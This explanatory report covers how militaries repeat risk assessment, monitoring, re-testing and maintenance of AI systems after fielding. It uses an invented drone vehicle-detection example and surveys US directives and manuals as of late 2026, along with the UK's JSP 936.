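# Risk Assessment, Monitoring, Re-testing and Maintenance of Military AI Systems After Fielding

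## What has to be repeated after a military AI system is fielded

A military AI system is software, usually built around a model trained on data, that armed forces use for work such as reading imagery, planning supply, steering vehicles or picking out targets. Before troops receive it, testers measure how it behaves under stated conditions, and an official decides whether the results are good enough. The system is fielded once military users have it for real work, and it may stay in service for years. Its software, hardware, users and operating conditions all change during that time, so some of the early checking has to be repeated. The repeated work consists of risk assessment, monitoring, re-testing and maintenance.

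The vehicle finder, an invented example, is a model that marks trucks and armoured vehicles in drone video so that an analyst can look at the marks instead of watching hours of empty road. Testers flew it over one region, mostly green farmland, where it found 90 of every 100 vehicles, and the army accepted it. A year later the unit moved to a drier region where traffic throws up dust. Then technicians fitted a new camera to the drone, and a few months after that the supplier sent an updated model. The figure of 90 in 100 is still in the file, but it was measured with the old model and the old camera over a different landscape.

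The usual way of testing weapons has an end point. In the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a scientific committee advising the US Department of the Air Force (DAF) described the sequence. Developmental testing checks the technical specifications. Operational testing checks whether representative crews can do the mission with the system. Some time after fielding comes a milestone called full operational capability, which marks the completion of testing and development. The committee concluded that this procedure, which had served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years, fails for AI, and called it a certainty that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data. (The contrast is a little too sharp, since the Air Force also does follow-on testing of aircraft.)

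### The four activities and what starts them

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong in a given use, how likely and how bad it would be, and whether someone with the authority to accept that risk will do so. It produces a written judgement that sets limits on use. For the vehicle finder, it might say that analysts may use a mark as a reason to look again but never as the only ground for a strike. The official who accepts the risk and the commander who must keep within the limits both act on this judgement. Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, ask for separate assessments for specific environments once a system is in use. These should cover operational risks, such as a missed vehicle, and leave out project risks, such as late delivery. The move to the dusty region therefore needs its own assessment.

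Monitoring means collecting and checking data on a system's inputs, outputs and use while it is in service. The vehicle finder could log the contrast of each frame, the number of marks per flight hour and the share of marks that analysts reject. These figures don't include the vehicles it missed, so someone also has to watch a sample of the video and mark it by hand. The reports and alarms go to the program office, the government team that buys the system and is responsible for it throughout its service life. *Principles into Practice*, a British discussion tool made with the defence laboratory Dstl, includes acting on the reports in its description of monitoring. That seems right, because collecting data has no effect on the system unless someone uses it.

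Re-testing means running tests again after a material change, which is a change in software, hardware, mission or environment large enough to need new tests or a new review. It is also due when an earlier result reaches its expiry condition, a date or event set in advance after which the result no longer counts. Much of the work is regression testing, which reruns old tests to check whether what used to work still does. The National Academies committee wants testers to evaluate a retrained model under both the earlier conditions and the newly observed ones, so a model updated with dusty footage would also have to be tested again over farmland. The program office uses the results to decide whether to release the update, restrict it or roll back to the earlier version.

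Maintenance includes repair, security patches, recalibration, retraining and any other work that keeps the system working and current. This work changes the system, and testers need a record of each change, which may not get written. Assaad and Hepworth observe that hardware upkeep can follow a schedule while software upkeep is hard to forecast, and that separate teams may manage a system's operation and its maintenance. In the vehicle finder example, the technician who fits the new camera is doing a routine parts swap and may not know that it alters every picture the model receives. If the record of the swap doesn't reach the testers, they won't re-test the system.

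Any of these activities can start on a date, after an event or in response to a measured signal. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, a paper from a field with similar problems, contrasts periodic audits, which an organization starts for itself, with duties that follow automatically from a trigger specified in advance. Writers on defence want some of each. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit of practices that 49 military, legal, technical and other experts helped to write, advises deciding before development how long a system may run without review, update or re-test. Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues, in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, ask for reassessment after significant modifications. For the vehicle finder, the triggers might look like this:

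| Activity | Date | Event | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Yearly review | Move to the dusty region | Hand count shows more missed vehicles |
| Monitoring | Weekly hand check of sampled video | Extra sampling on the first flights in a new region | Extra sampling when analysts reject more marks |
| Re-testing | Expiry date of the acceptance test | New camera, or an update from the supplier | Share of vehicles found falls below a set floor |
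| Maintenance | Scheduled camera calibration | Broken part, or a newly found security flaw | Image contrast drops out of its normal range |

The triggers fail in different ways. A scheduled date arrives whether or not anything has changed, and may come too late. An event works as a trigger only if whoever causes it tells the program office, so an unannounced supplier update triggers nothing. A signal works only if data comes back from the field and someone has chosen a threshold.

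### How one activity leads to the next

Suppose analysts in the dusty region start rejecting more marks. A hand count of sampled video then shows that the vehicle finder catches only 70 of every 100 vehicles. The program office reopens the risk assessment, and the commander orders analysts to watch the dusty roads themselves for now. The assessors conclude that this won't work in the long term and that the model needs an update. The developer retrains it on footage from the new region, and testers try the new version on both landscapes before units receive it. Monitoring then starts again with new alarm thresholds, because the old ones were set for the old model.

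The National Academies committee described much the same loop and the equipment it needs. Aircraft have to record sensor data in a form that developers can train on, and then get the data back to them. Many commercial tools for this assume a constant, fast connection, which forward units often lack, especially in a crisis. Trained people in the field would therefore have to do some of the retraining and re-testing, and send the new version to a central system later. Until then, different units could be running different versions. In 2023, the committee knew of no off-the-shelf product that met these needs.

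Frequent updates also create problems for users. The AutoPractices Project recommends changing the training whenever the system changes, and it notes that a system is easier to predict when its interface does not constantly change. Both points are reasons to avoid a fast update cycle. An analyst who has learned over six months that the vehicle finder misses trucks under trees may be wrong about that after an update.

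### What can change in different types of system

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software explicitly, but a trained model learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody can tell from its code how it will handle a truck in a dust cloud. One consequence, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), an international standard, is that a model's outputs are probabilistic, so some will be wrong and formal tests of correctness can give only limited guarantees. Another is that its performance can decay through drift. In data drift, the inputs change, as when dust fills the frame. In concept drift, the desired output changes, as it would if the army decided to count armed pickups as military vehicles. According to the standard, the desired behaviour of ordinary software changes too, but measuring the deviation by checking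 inputs and outputs is possible only with models.

The type of system determines how much else can change. A fixed model keeps the same weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, until someone replaces it. Its camera, surroundings and users can still change, so ISO/IEC applies "continuous validation", meaning tests after deployment, even to systems that do not learn in service.

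A periodically retrained model changes in steps. Each version can have a number and a date, so testers can compare it with the previous one and the program office can roll back. The hazard is that a new version may perform better in dust but worse on farmland.

A supplier that hosts a language model on its own computers can change the model, the standing instructions sent with every request, or the filters on the answers. Unless the contract requires notice, the customer may not know about a change, because the product name can stay the same. The customer can return to the old version only if the supplier keeps it available.

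An AI agent carries out tasks in several steps, often by operating other software. An agent with memory also stores notes from earlier tasks and uses them in later ones, so two copies with identical weights can behave differently after a month with different units. Testers must choose which memory to test with, and results from a blank memory may not predict either copy's behavior well. The AutoPractices Project based its practices on experience with existing technology and expects that some will need to be adapted for agents.

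### Who does the work

The program office holds the contract and writes the test plan. The developer, often a private company, builds and retrains the model and usually knows the most about its training data. Independent testers check the developer's claims. The AutoPractices Project advises governments to run their own tests on systems they buy and to treat existing results, including those from allies, as only one consideration.

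Another official grants the authorization to operate, a formal decision that a system's cybersecurity risk is acceptable and that it may run on military networks. This authorization does not establish that the system still does its job, so the vehicle finder could hold a valid one while missing 30 vehicles in 100. Commanders decide where to use the system and for what. Operators, here the analysts, work with it daily and are often the first to notice problems. Lawyers review changes that raise questions about lawful use.

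Most of the difficulty lies in the handovers between these people. Dorsey and colleagues warn against developers, operators and lawyers each doing their own job without knowing what the others assume. They want developers to stay involved after deployment, for instance in analysing incidents, and operators to take part in planning. Assaad and Hepworth more simply call for assigning one or more people to each recurring activity in each phase and writing the assignment down. In the US Department of Defense (DoD) responsible-AI toolkit, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* includes questions about how responsibilities change at each stage and what plans teams have for overseeing vendors. Such questions are useful at the start of a project, but a team can answer them once and never revisit them.

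### The IEEE lifecycle framework

The most detailed attempt to place all this work within a system's life is IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024), a white paper on autonomous and intelligent systems in defence. It comes from a research group at the Standards Association of IEEE, the engineers' professional body. The group divided the life of a system into nine stages:

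1. the time before development, when officials settle why the military wants the system and what it must do
2. research and development
3. buying the system
4. testing it, both against its specification and against what its users need
5. preparing people, through education, training and a good fit between system and user
6. political and strategic decisions
7. command at the operational level, where staffs plan whole campaigns
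8. use by units in the field
9. a review, after which the system is used again or retired

Some of these have to come in order, the group noted, while many overlap.

The group treated five activities as continuing across all nine stages: risk assessment; monitoring, testing, hardware and software updates, interoperability and maintenance, grouped as one activity; the evaluation of legal, ethical and policy concerns; the transfer of responsibility, accountability and knowledge; and training and human-system integration. Testing and training therefore appear both as stages and as continuing work. Putting updates and testing under one heading makes some sense, because a system should not be updated without being re-tested. But it also makes it harder to see that different people do these jobs, for different reasons and at different times.

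*Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* (Conn and Bode, 2025) argues that governments and militaries should adopt the framework. Commanders and operators can foresee what a conventional weapon will do, so when something goes wrong, the fault can usually be traced to the user, the maker or physical damage. An AI system is most autonomous when it is used, and people have more control over it earlier, while they design, test and buy it. The paper therefore argues that responsibility must extend to those earlier decisions, which requires a detailed map of who decides what. Continuing activities belong on the map because people stay accountable, and outputs stay as expected, only if those activities are repeated. Testing should continue throughout the lifecycle to confirm that old faults are gone and to find new ones "before the system does something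 it should not".

The case for repeating the work is sound, but the case for this particular framework is weaker. Conn and Bode helped to write it, so they are judging their own work when they call it the most comprehensive of its kind. *Map of Practices* (2025) makes the same claim, but it comes from the AutoPractices Project, which Bode leads and Conn belongs to, and Bode prepared it with Anna Nadibaidze. Neither publication compares organizations that use the framework with those that do not. Conn and Bode also list the continuing activities without intervals or triggers, so a program office would still have to work out when the vehicle finder is due for a re-test. The framework is also not binding. IEEE records it as a white paper and lists no standard, in force or in preparation, from the same group.

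Assaad and Hepworth reduced the framework to four stages (plan, design, develop, deploy) and three continuing activities, explaining that their focus was technical. They kept risk assessment but split up the item that joins testing, monitoring, updates and maintenance, putting testing in the development stage and maintenance in deployment. That looks like a loss for a fielded system. They mention re-certifying a model to deal with drift, but a re-test after the camera swap has no obvious place in their scheme.

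Part of the disagreement is about the word "lifecycle". Dorsey and colleagues explain that engineers mean a sequence of phases with some loops, while lawyers and political scientists tend to mean a process that keeps returning to earlier stages. ISO/IEC offers a workable middle position, in which stages show dependencies but can run at the same time and repeat. Either definition works for the vehicle finder, provided that it is re-tested after getting a new camera. Dorsey and colleagues warn that both could lead to a checklist that looks like oversight but constrains nobody.

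Several kinds of evidence can help show whether militaries do this work and whether it helps. Written rules set out what each party must do for the others, but not whether they do it. A program office can use statistical and engineering theory to work out how many hand-checked vehicles it needs to distinguish a fall from 90 in 100 to 70 in 100 from chance. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a single change, such as a change of camera, but under simpler conditions than those of war. Fielded systems and their accidents provide evidence from real conditions, but usually with several causes that are hard to separate. Audits come closest to the daily work because auditors can ask for the test report and check that it exists.

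## What United States rules require after fielding

US rules on military AI come in layers. Congress passes statutes, the president gives orders to the departments, and the DoD issues directives, instructions and manuals. The military services and their program offices have to follow all of these. The DoD also publishes guidebooks and toolkits, which only give advice. (Newer documents carry the name Department of War, a secondary title that, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains, comes from an executive order of September 2025.)

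Whether a requirement comes from statute matters more than it used to, because the department's AI strategy of January 2026 provides for a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. Nearly every duty to re-test or monitor a fielded system comes from a directive, an instruction or a manual, so in principle the board could waive it.

### Re-testing a weapon after a change

The strictest rules apply to weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. The vehicle finder falls outside the directive as long as it flies on an unarmed drone and marks video for analysts.

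Suppose the army builds the same model into an armed drone. If the drone fires only at vehicles that an operator has picked, it is a semi-autonomous weapon, even though the software suggests the targets. If it picks and attacks vehicles on its own after launch, it is an autonomous weapon. The testing rules cover both weapons, but only autonomous weapons also need approval by senior officials.

After initial operational test and evaluation, the first round of operational testing, any further change to the weapon requires suitable tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon does this testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads operational testing for the whole department, sets the standards and directs what data the service must collect. Testers check the software, using automated tools and simulation where feasible, and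 look for new operating states. If the director orders it, they test each new or revised state separately. If the change affects how the weapon moves between states, the whole weapon may need a new operational test.

The directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. A state transition matrix records which states can follow which. For the semi-autonomous drone, an invented matrix might look like this:

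| Present state | Next: search | Next: track | Next: wait for operator | Next: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | yes | no | no |
| Track | yes | – | yes | no |
| Wait for operator | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Attack | yes | no | no | – |

Now an update lets the drone attack a vehicle that it is tracking if an enemy jams the radio link. One cell, from "track" to "attack", changes from no to yes. There is no new state, and separate tests of tracking and attacking would come out as before. But the drone can now attack without anyone's consent, and only a test of the whole sequence would show it. (This change would also make the drone an autonomous weapon, so it would need senior approval as well.)

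A retrained model is harder to fit into this scheme. The drone still goes through the same states in the same order, but it may now mistake a tractor for an armoured truck, and the matrix does not show that. The general rule about further changes still applies, but its purpose is to protect critical safety features, which the directive does not list. On an armed drone, telling tractors from armoured trucks ought to count as one, but finding 90 vehicles in 100 instead of 70 probably doesn't, because a drone that misses a truck has not attacked anything by mistake. A program office could therefore satisfy this part of the directive with an update that makes the weapon much worse at finding targets.

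The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required "a regression test of the software" after any change. The 2023 edition is less specific and refers instead to "best-available DoD means and methods", though the duty still amounts to regression testing. The rule for new operating states changed more. The 2012 edition required tests of a new state automatically, whereas the 2023 edition requires them only if the director orders them. The newer wording allows better methods, but it also allows less testing.

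### When senior officials must approve a weapon again

An autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Some uses are exempt. For example, a weapon does not need these approvals when it defends a base or crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises it and it aims only at objects such as missiles.

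The Department of Defense requires both approvals again if a modified weapon differs substantially from the approved one in any of these respects:

- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments it is meant for
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures to expect from an enemy

The difference must also be large enough to take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval.

If the autonomous version of the drone is approved for attacks on military vehicles over farmland, an army that wants to use it against small boats needs a new approval from the officials. It probably also needs one to use the drone in the dusty region, if the original approval covered only farmland. The new camera is not on the list, so it requires tests, but it needs a new approval only if it also leads to a substantial change in one of the listed respects.

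It is unclear whether retraining triggers a new review, because the directive does not define "algorithm." The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on testing AI-enabled systems, defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. By that definition, a developer who retrains the vehicle finder on dusty footage uses the old algorithm to create a new model, so a program manager could conclude that retraining alone never triggers a new review. That would be a strange result, since the model picks the drone's targets. The manual's definition is not binding on the directive, but nothing in the directive rules it out.

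Whether the drone needs a second review also depends largely on how broadly officials worded the first approval. If they approved it for vehicles in open country, using it in the dusty region requires no second review. The service that owns the weapon initially decides whether to submit it for review. A working group from the offices concerned can advise the service, but only if asked.

A change of use can require new approval even if the weapon itself is unchanged. For example, a commander with an exempt base-defence gun needs specific approval to send it forward to attack enemy vehicles on its own. Outsiders have little chance of finding out how often commanders seek such approval. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

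The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules, so a weapon exempted from the reviews would still need tests after later changes.

### Re-testing other AI systems

The main re-testing rules for the unarmed vehicle finder are in the 2024 manual, number 5000.101. It covers AI-enabled systems that the department buys, armed or not, and focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled (here, video frames with the trucks marked).

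Under the Department of Defense's manual, the program manager must write a maintenance plan that includes the criteria for new operational tests after fielding. The test strategy must include the measures of performance that will need to be reassessed during service, and the manual gives new sensors, new data and new data feeds as reasons. The camera swap is a clear example of a new sensor. Testers must also establish when, how and how often the developer trains the model, and which tests must follow. They must trace how the model's inputs or outputs have changed between versions, and relate any change in performance to earlier tests.

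The manual leaves the criteria to the program manager. Its wording would allow a plan that calls for new tests after every camera change, but also one that calls for them only once the vehicle finder misses half of all vehicles. The director's office provides some protection against the second kind of plan by reviewing the test documents of programs on its oversight list. Other programs have to rely on the judgement of their own service.

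Under the manual, testers also need an independent test set, which shares no item with the developer's data and which the developer never sees. Otherwise a retrained vehicle finder might score well only because it had learned those particular roads. The set should grow over time, so footage from the dusty region ought to end up in it. Testers also have to consider that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, so even a routine retraining with no new footage yields an untested model. When they evaluate the system as a whole, they have to consider that compressing a model to run on a smaller computer can affect its results.

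The manual does not cover generative AI, which includes large language models, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for these types have matured. A chatbot that drafts supply plans currently has no detailed operational test manual of the kind that covers the vehicle finder.

It is uncertain whether the manual was still in force in December 2026. Its parent, Instruction 5000.98, clearly still applied in September, because the department's new software instruction requires testers to follow it. That instruction's testing rules cite other manuals in the same series but not 5000.101. The omission is only weak evidence that the manual had lapsed, because the instruction covers software in general.

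The department's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing also covers retraining and updates. The guidebook is advisory, so a program office that departs from it breaks no rule, whether or not the department still recommends it.

### Monitoring and repeated risk assessment

The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 had no rule about monitoring fielded weapons for changes that require new tests, but the 2023 edition has several. The Department of Defense now requires the service that owns a weapon to provide for monitoring that identifies when a change in its design or operating environment calls for more testing. If the weapon needs senior approval, the approving officials must verify before fielding that a monitoring regime is in place for the environment, the input data and the way people use the weapon. They must also see proof that the developer can reprogram the weapon fast enough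 to correct unintended behaviour found later. Services must also review training and tactics periodically so that operators and commanders still understand the weapon's limits.

The 2024 manual requires a monitoring plan for other AI systems. Testers must support automatic alerts, timely detection of data drift, and a way to return to an earlier version or switch to a safer mode.

A broader instruction, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on September 8, 2026. It applies to all of the department's software except early research and prototypes. For each AI-enabled capability, services and agencies must determine the risks of the particular use, set measurable performance benchmarks, and verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory. They must then make sure someone monitors the benchmarks continuously while the capability is in operation.

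Read plainly, the rule covers the vehicle finder, and *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes it in equally general terms. But it appears in a part of the instruction about using AI to write software, so a program office could argue that it applies only to coding tools. The rule also gives no figure for how far a benchmark may fall before someone has to act. The word "continuously" is hard to apply literally to the share of vehicles found, because only a hand count can show that share.

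The Responsible AI Toolkit (Tradewind AI) is guidance, but it has the longest list of things to monitor. Once a system is in use, the list includes drift, misuse, unplanned uses, and loss of skill among the people who work with the system. It advises teams to repeat risk assessments on a regular schedule and to plan to update them when the system gains new functions, when it is trained on data outside the original scope, or when the technology or political situation around it changes. For a weapon covered by Directive 3000.09, such changes can also restart the formal review.

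The toolkit recommends that a retirement plan include conditions under which the system automatically goes out of use, which none of the binding rules contains. For the vehicle finder, one such condition might be two missed annual tests in a row. Elsewhere, the toolkit's advice is too loose to enforce. Under the toolkit, teams should retrain models "sufficiently and frequently enough to remain relevant", which almost any schedule could satisfy.

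Program offices still have to take some account of the toolkit, because the 2024 manual requires operational testing to fit into the life cycle that the toolkit describes. Test strategies must also show that a system meets the department's ethical principles, one of which is that testing continues throughout a system's life. The manual refers readers to the toolkit for the details.

### Security authorization and maintenance

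The Department of War now requires its services and agencies to work towards continuous authorization, in which an official uses new evidence to keep a system's authorization to operate current for as long as the software is in use. Under the older method, an official reviews a file of evidence and makes a decision that holds for a fixed term. With continuous authorization, when a developer changes the code, an automated pipeline builds the new version, tests it, scans it for security flaws, and records the software's components and where they came from. Officials elsewhere in the department are supposed to accept this evidence instead of repeating the assessment. Software teams must still plan for periodic cybersecurity tests by an independent government team.

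Most of this evidence concerns code, so a continuous authorization is no better than the older kind for judging whether the model still finds trucks. But if the supplier sends a retrained model, the records give the program office a dated sign that something changed, which the camera technician's parts log may not provide.

The department's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* of 2025 is guidance on fitting the security process to AI. The September instruction made it binding for AI tools used to develop the department's own software. Services may use such tools only if they meet the guide's security requirements and have formal approval. The instruction does not extend this requirement to the vehicle finder, which is a product and not a coding tool.

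The same instruction encourages the services to use AI to modernize their software, so AI may write a growing share of maintenance code. A person has to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that matter for safety or security, and the developers remain accountable for the result. Teams must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test software. If a coding tool puts the same mistake into many systems, program offices could use these records to find the affected systems.

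Software makers must report critical security flaws within a time limit as a condition of continued use. The security requirements for software must also cover rollback. The rules cover hardware in much less detail. A new camera counts as a new sensor under the 2024 manual, but neither the manual nor the instruction requires the technician who installs it to tell the testers.

### What changed in 2026

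The January strategy set the department a target of fielding new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) within 30 days of their release. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* also describes an order containing a new policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

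The extent of the waiver board's power is unclear. The board can't waive the federal law that requires major weapon programs to complete initial operational testing before full production. Most rules about what happens afterwards, including re-testing a changed model, are the department's own. Directive 3000.09 is one of them, but it already has a waiver procedure controlled by the deputy secretary, and it is unclear whether the board can bypass that procedure.

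A dispute with a supplier can also force a change to a fielded system. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to immediately stop using technology from the AI company Anthropic. The company had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. After such an order, an office that has built a tool on the company's model must switch to a different model or do without the tool. Replacing the model is a major software change, and an immediate ban leaves no time to test the replacement first.

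In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, writes in *Noteworthy* that the 2023 edition was the first major update since 2012.

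The update was due on 3 September 2026. In mid-August the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 edition, and by early December there was no public sign of a newer one. The 2023 text is therefore still the one to use, though a replacement may exist or be close.

Senator Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze how the changes might increase the danger to US troops, including from friendly fire. He also warned that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead another country to restrict US bases or overflights, which gives an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded US system.

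The memorandum addresses assurance as well as speed. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines to include the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. Systems must also be robust, which includes maintaining some level of performance outside the intended conditions. That is a demanding standard for a vehicle finder trained on green farmland. The memorandum also bars any company from having the ability to make material changes to an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the contract terms are good enough, this would prevent unannounced updates to a language model that runs on the supplier's own computers.

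The White House also ordered officials to submit standard methods for testing AI, including systems already in service, within 120 days, by 3 October. A separate policy on governing AI in national security systems was due in September. The memorandum also rescinded its predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, and its associated guidance. DefenseScoop described the memorandum as reversing several Biden-era oversight requirements. Until the new policy and methods are public, it is hard to tell how much of the old oversight they replace.

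Congress has so far mostly demanded information about Directive 3000.09. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires regular reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision requires re-testing. The bill now before Congress could change that. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons for it in the summer of 2026, but they are not yet law. If Congress requires re-testing by statute, the January board will have no power to waive it.

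### The argument over speed and assurance

The White House says earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with undue bureaucracy and let the military become dependent on single suppliers, while rival countries kept fielding their own systems with little regard for human oversight. It also says members of the public could use better models than the people responsible for national security. It concludes that troops should get the most advanced models without delay, from several suppliers, and that the government should remove unnecessary barriers.

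The September instruction also gives engineering reasons for releasing software often. Frequent releases reveal problems early, and small releases are easier to test and undo than large ones. The Department of War treats software as never finished, and testing and security checks should be "continuous activities, not final gates".

While analysts in the dusty region wait six months for testers to clear an update, they use a model that misses 30 of every 100 vehicles. Past approval does not make the old version safe. When an enemy already knows about a security flaw, updating quickly is the cautious choice.

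Kane and Chaudhry objected in August 2026 that evaluation capacity has not kept up. In a hypothetical case, twelve offices use the same hosted language model for different jobs, and one test team needs ten working days to check a new release for one job. Each release then requires 120 team-days of work. To finish within thirty calendar days, or about 21 working days, the department would need six teams. Two teams would take twelve weeks. If a new model came out every two months, those two teams could do only about 84 team-days of work between releases, and their backlog would grow each time.

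Automation can shorten the ten days, but it saves more time on some testing tasks than on others. A computer can rerun ten thousand old questions overnight. People still have to write new questions when the job changes and check whether staff officers have become too ready to accept a wrong answer.

The rules also apply the shortest timetable to the systems with the least developed operational test procedures. The department wants to field frontier models within 30 days, but these models are generative, and the 2024 test manual leaves out generative AI. The test methods due in October could fill this gap if they are good and the program offices that need them have access to them.

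Kane and Chaudhry's objection does not show that 30 days is always too short. Nothing in the memorandum prevents an office from starting a new model on low-risk work, keeping the previous version running beside it and widening the new model's use as results come in. But anyone can check whether an office met the 30-day target, while the duties to monitor and re-test mostly have no number to check against. An office that runs short of time will probably put the target first, because it will expect its superiors to ask about it.

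### Duties by activity

The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. "Binding" means services and program offices must comply unless someone with the authority grants a waiver or exception.

| Activity | Trigger | Responsible office | Source | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-testing a weapon's safety features | Any change after initial operational testing | Owning service, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | Binding |
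| Repeating senior review of an autonomous weapon | Substantial change in algorithms, missions, environments, targets or countermeasures, outside the approved scope | Owning service submits; two under secretaries and the vice chairman decide at each stage | Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | Binding; deputy secretary can waive it in urgent need |
| Re-testing AI-enabled systems | Criteria in the program's own plan, such as a new sensor | Program manager and operational testers | Department of Defense, Manual 5000.101 | Binding as issued; current status uncertain; excludes generative AI |
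| Developmental re-testing | Retraining or update | Program office and developmental testers | Guidebook of February 2025 | Advice |
| Monitoring a weapon | Throughout service | Owning service, with the department's research and testing offices | Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | Binding |
| Monitoring AI performance benchmarks | Continuously during operation | Service or agency | Department of War, September 2026 instruction | Binding; scope open to argument |
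| Repeating risk assessment | Regular schedule, new functions, drift or changed context | Program team | Tradewind AI, Responsible AI Toolkit | Advice |
| Keeping security authorization current | New evidence from software changes and scans | Authorizing official, with evidence from the software team | Department of War, September 2026 instruction | Binding |
| Securing AI coding tools | Before use on the department's own software | Service or agency | Tailoring guide of 2025 | Binding for these tools through the September 2026 instruction |
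| Reviewing AI-written maintenance code | Change to a safety-critical or security-critical function | Service or agency, through its development teams | Department of War, September 2026 instruction | Binding |
| Fielding new frontier models | Within 30 days of release | The department | AI strategy of January 2026 | Department policy |
| Reviewing Directive 3000.09 itself | Every year | Secretary of Defense | White House, Memorandum 11 | Presidential order |

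## What allied rules, international commitments and weapons law require

Among US allies, the United Kingdom has published especially detailed rules for AI in service. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, covers most AI in British defence, from weapons to personnel software. Its examples include software that detects objects in surveillance video, so the vehicle finder falls under it even on an unarmed drone. (The US Directive 3000.09 would leave the unarmed version out.)

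JSP 936 is a directive to the ministry's own staff, who have to follow requirements worded with "must" but may depart from those worded with "should". It is not a statute, and suppliers have to follow only the parts included in their contracts. A cover note loosens the directive further by describing many requirements as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because the supporting tools are unfinished. A team that can't comply yet should understand the risk and plan how to comply. AI that was already in use when the directive was published has to comply only as far as possible.

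### British duties in service

Much of JSP 936 depends on the operational design domain, the set of conditions a system is meant to work in. For the vehicle finder, that is green farmland seen through the old camera. The UK Ministry of Defence requires staff to monitor whether the surroundings still fit this domain and, separately, whether the AI still performs well enough. Monitoring both is sensible because anyone can see the dust on the first day, while counting missed vehicles by hand takes longer. But the ministry requires these checks only at an "appropriate" rate and sets no figure.

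The rules on testing are firmer. After an update, testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new. The ministry says these tests should rule out problems such as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one, and model drift. Users must take part in the tests after retraining. If the AI moves to a system with different computing hardware or inputs, much as in the camera swap, staff must analyse the differences and deal with them.

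JSP 936 also requires staff to take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the right level has reviewed it. This works only if someone has set the bounds. If the performance target in the file is to find at least 85 of every 100 vehicles, staff would have to withdraw the vehicle finder once a hand count showed it was finding only 70. If the target is that analysts find the marks useful, the system could stay in use despite that count.

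### Who owns the risk and when they must reassess it

A system's risk owners must judge, for as long as it is in use, whether the evidence justifies troops' reliance on it. Each of the ministry's main organisations appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When developers hand a system to an operational organisation, that organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Before anyone reuses a model, including a retrained one, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have the relevant information about its assumptions, known errors and design conditions. The risk owner therefore has good reason to refuse a new version that a supplier delivers without notes.

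Once a year, each organisation's board must send a statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. The directive sets few other fixed intervals, and this one applies to the organisation as a whole, so a board could meet it every year without anyone re-testing the vehicle finder.

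Teams must assess ethical risk at the start of a project and again when "material changes to scope or outputs" suggest a different overall risk. If the context of use changes, staff must also re-examine how people control the system and who is accountable for it. The move to the dusty region requires this re-examination, and probably a new ethical assessment too, because the outputs get worse. Staff must assess safety risks early, manage them throughout the system's life and include them in the wider safety case, which is an assurance case about harm. But the directive lists no event that requires a new safety assessment.

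The ethical rating determines who has to approve the system. Decisions on minor and moderate risks stay within the organisation, while the gravest go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Teams rate the residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended, so the rating can become wrong once the system is in service. If an analyst is supposed to check every mark but stops after six uneventful months, the rating is wrong even though nobody has changed the scope.

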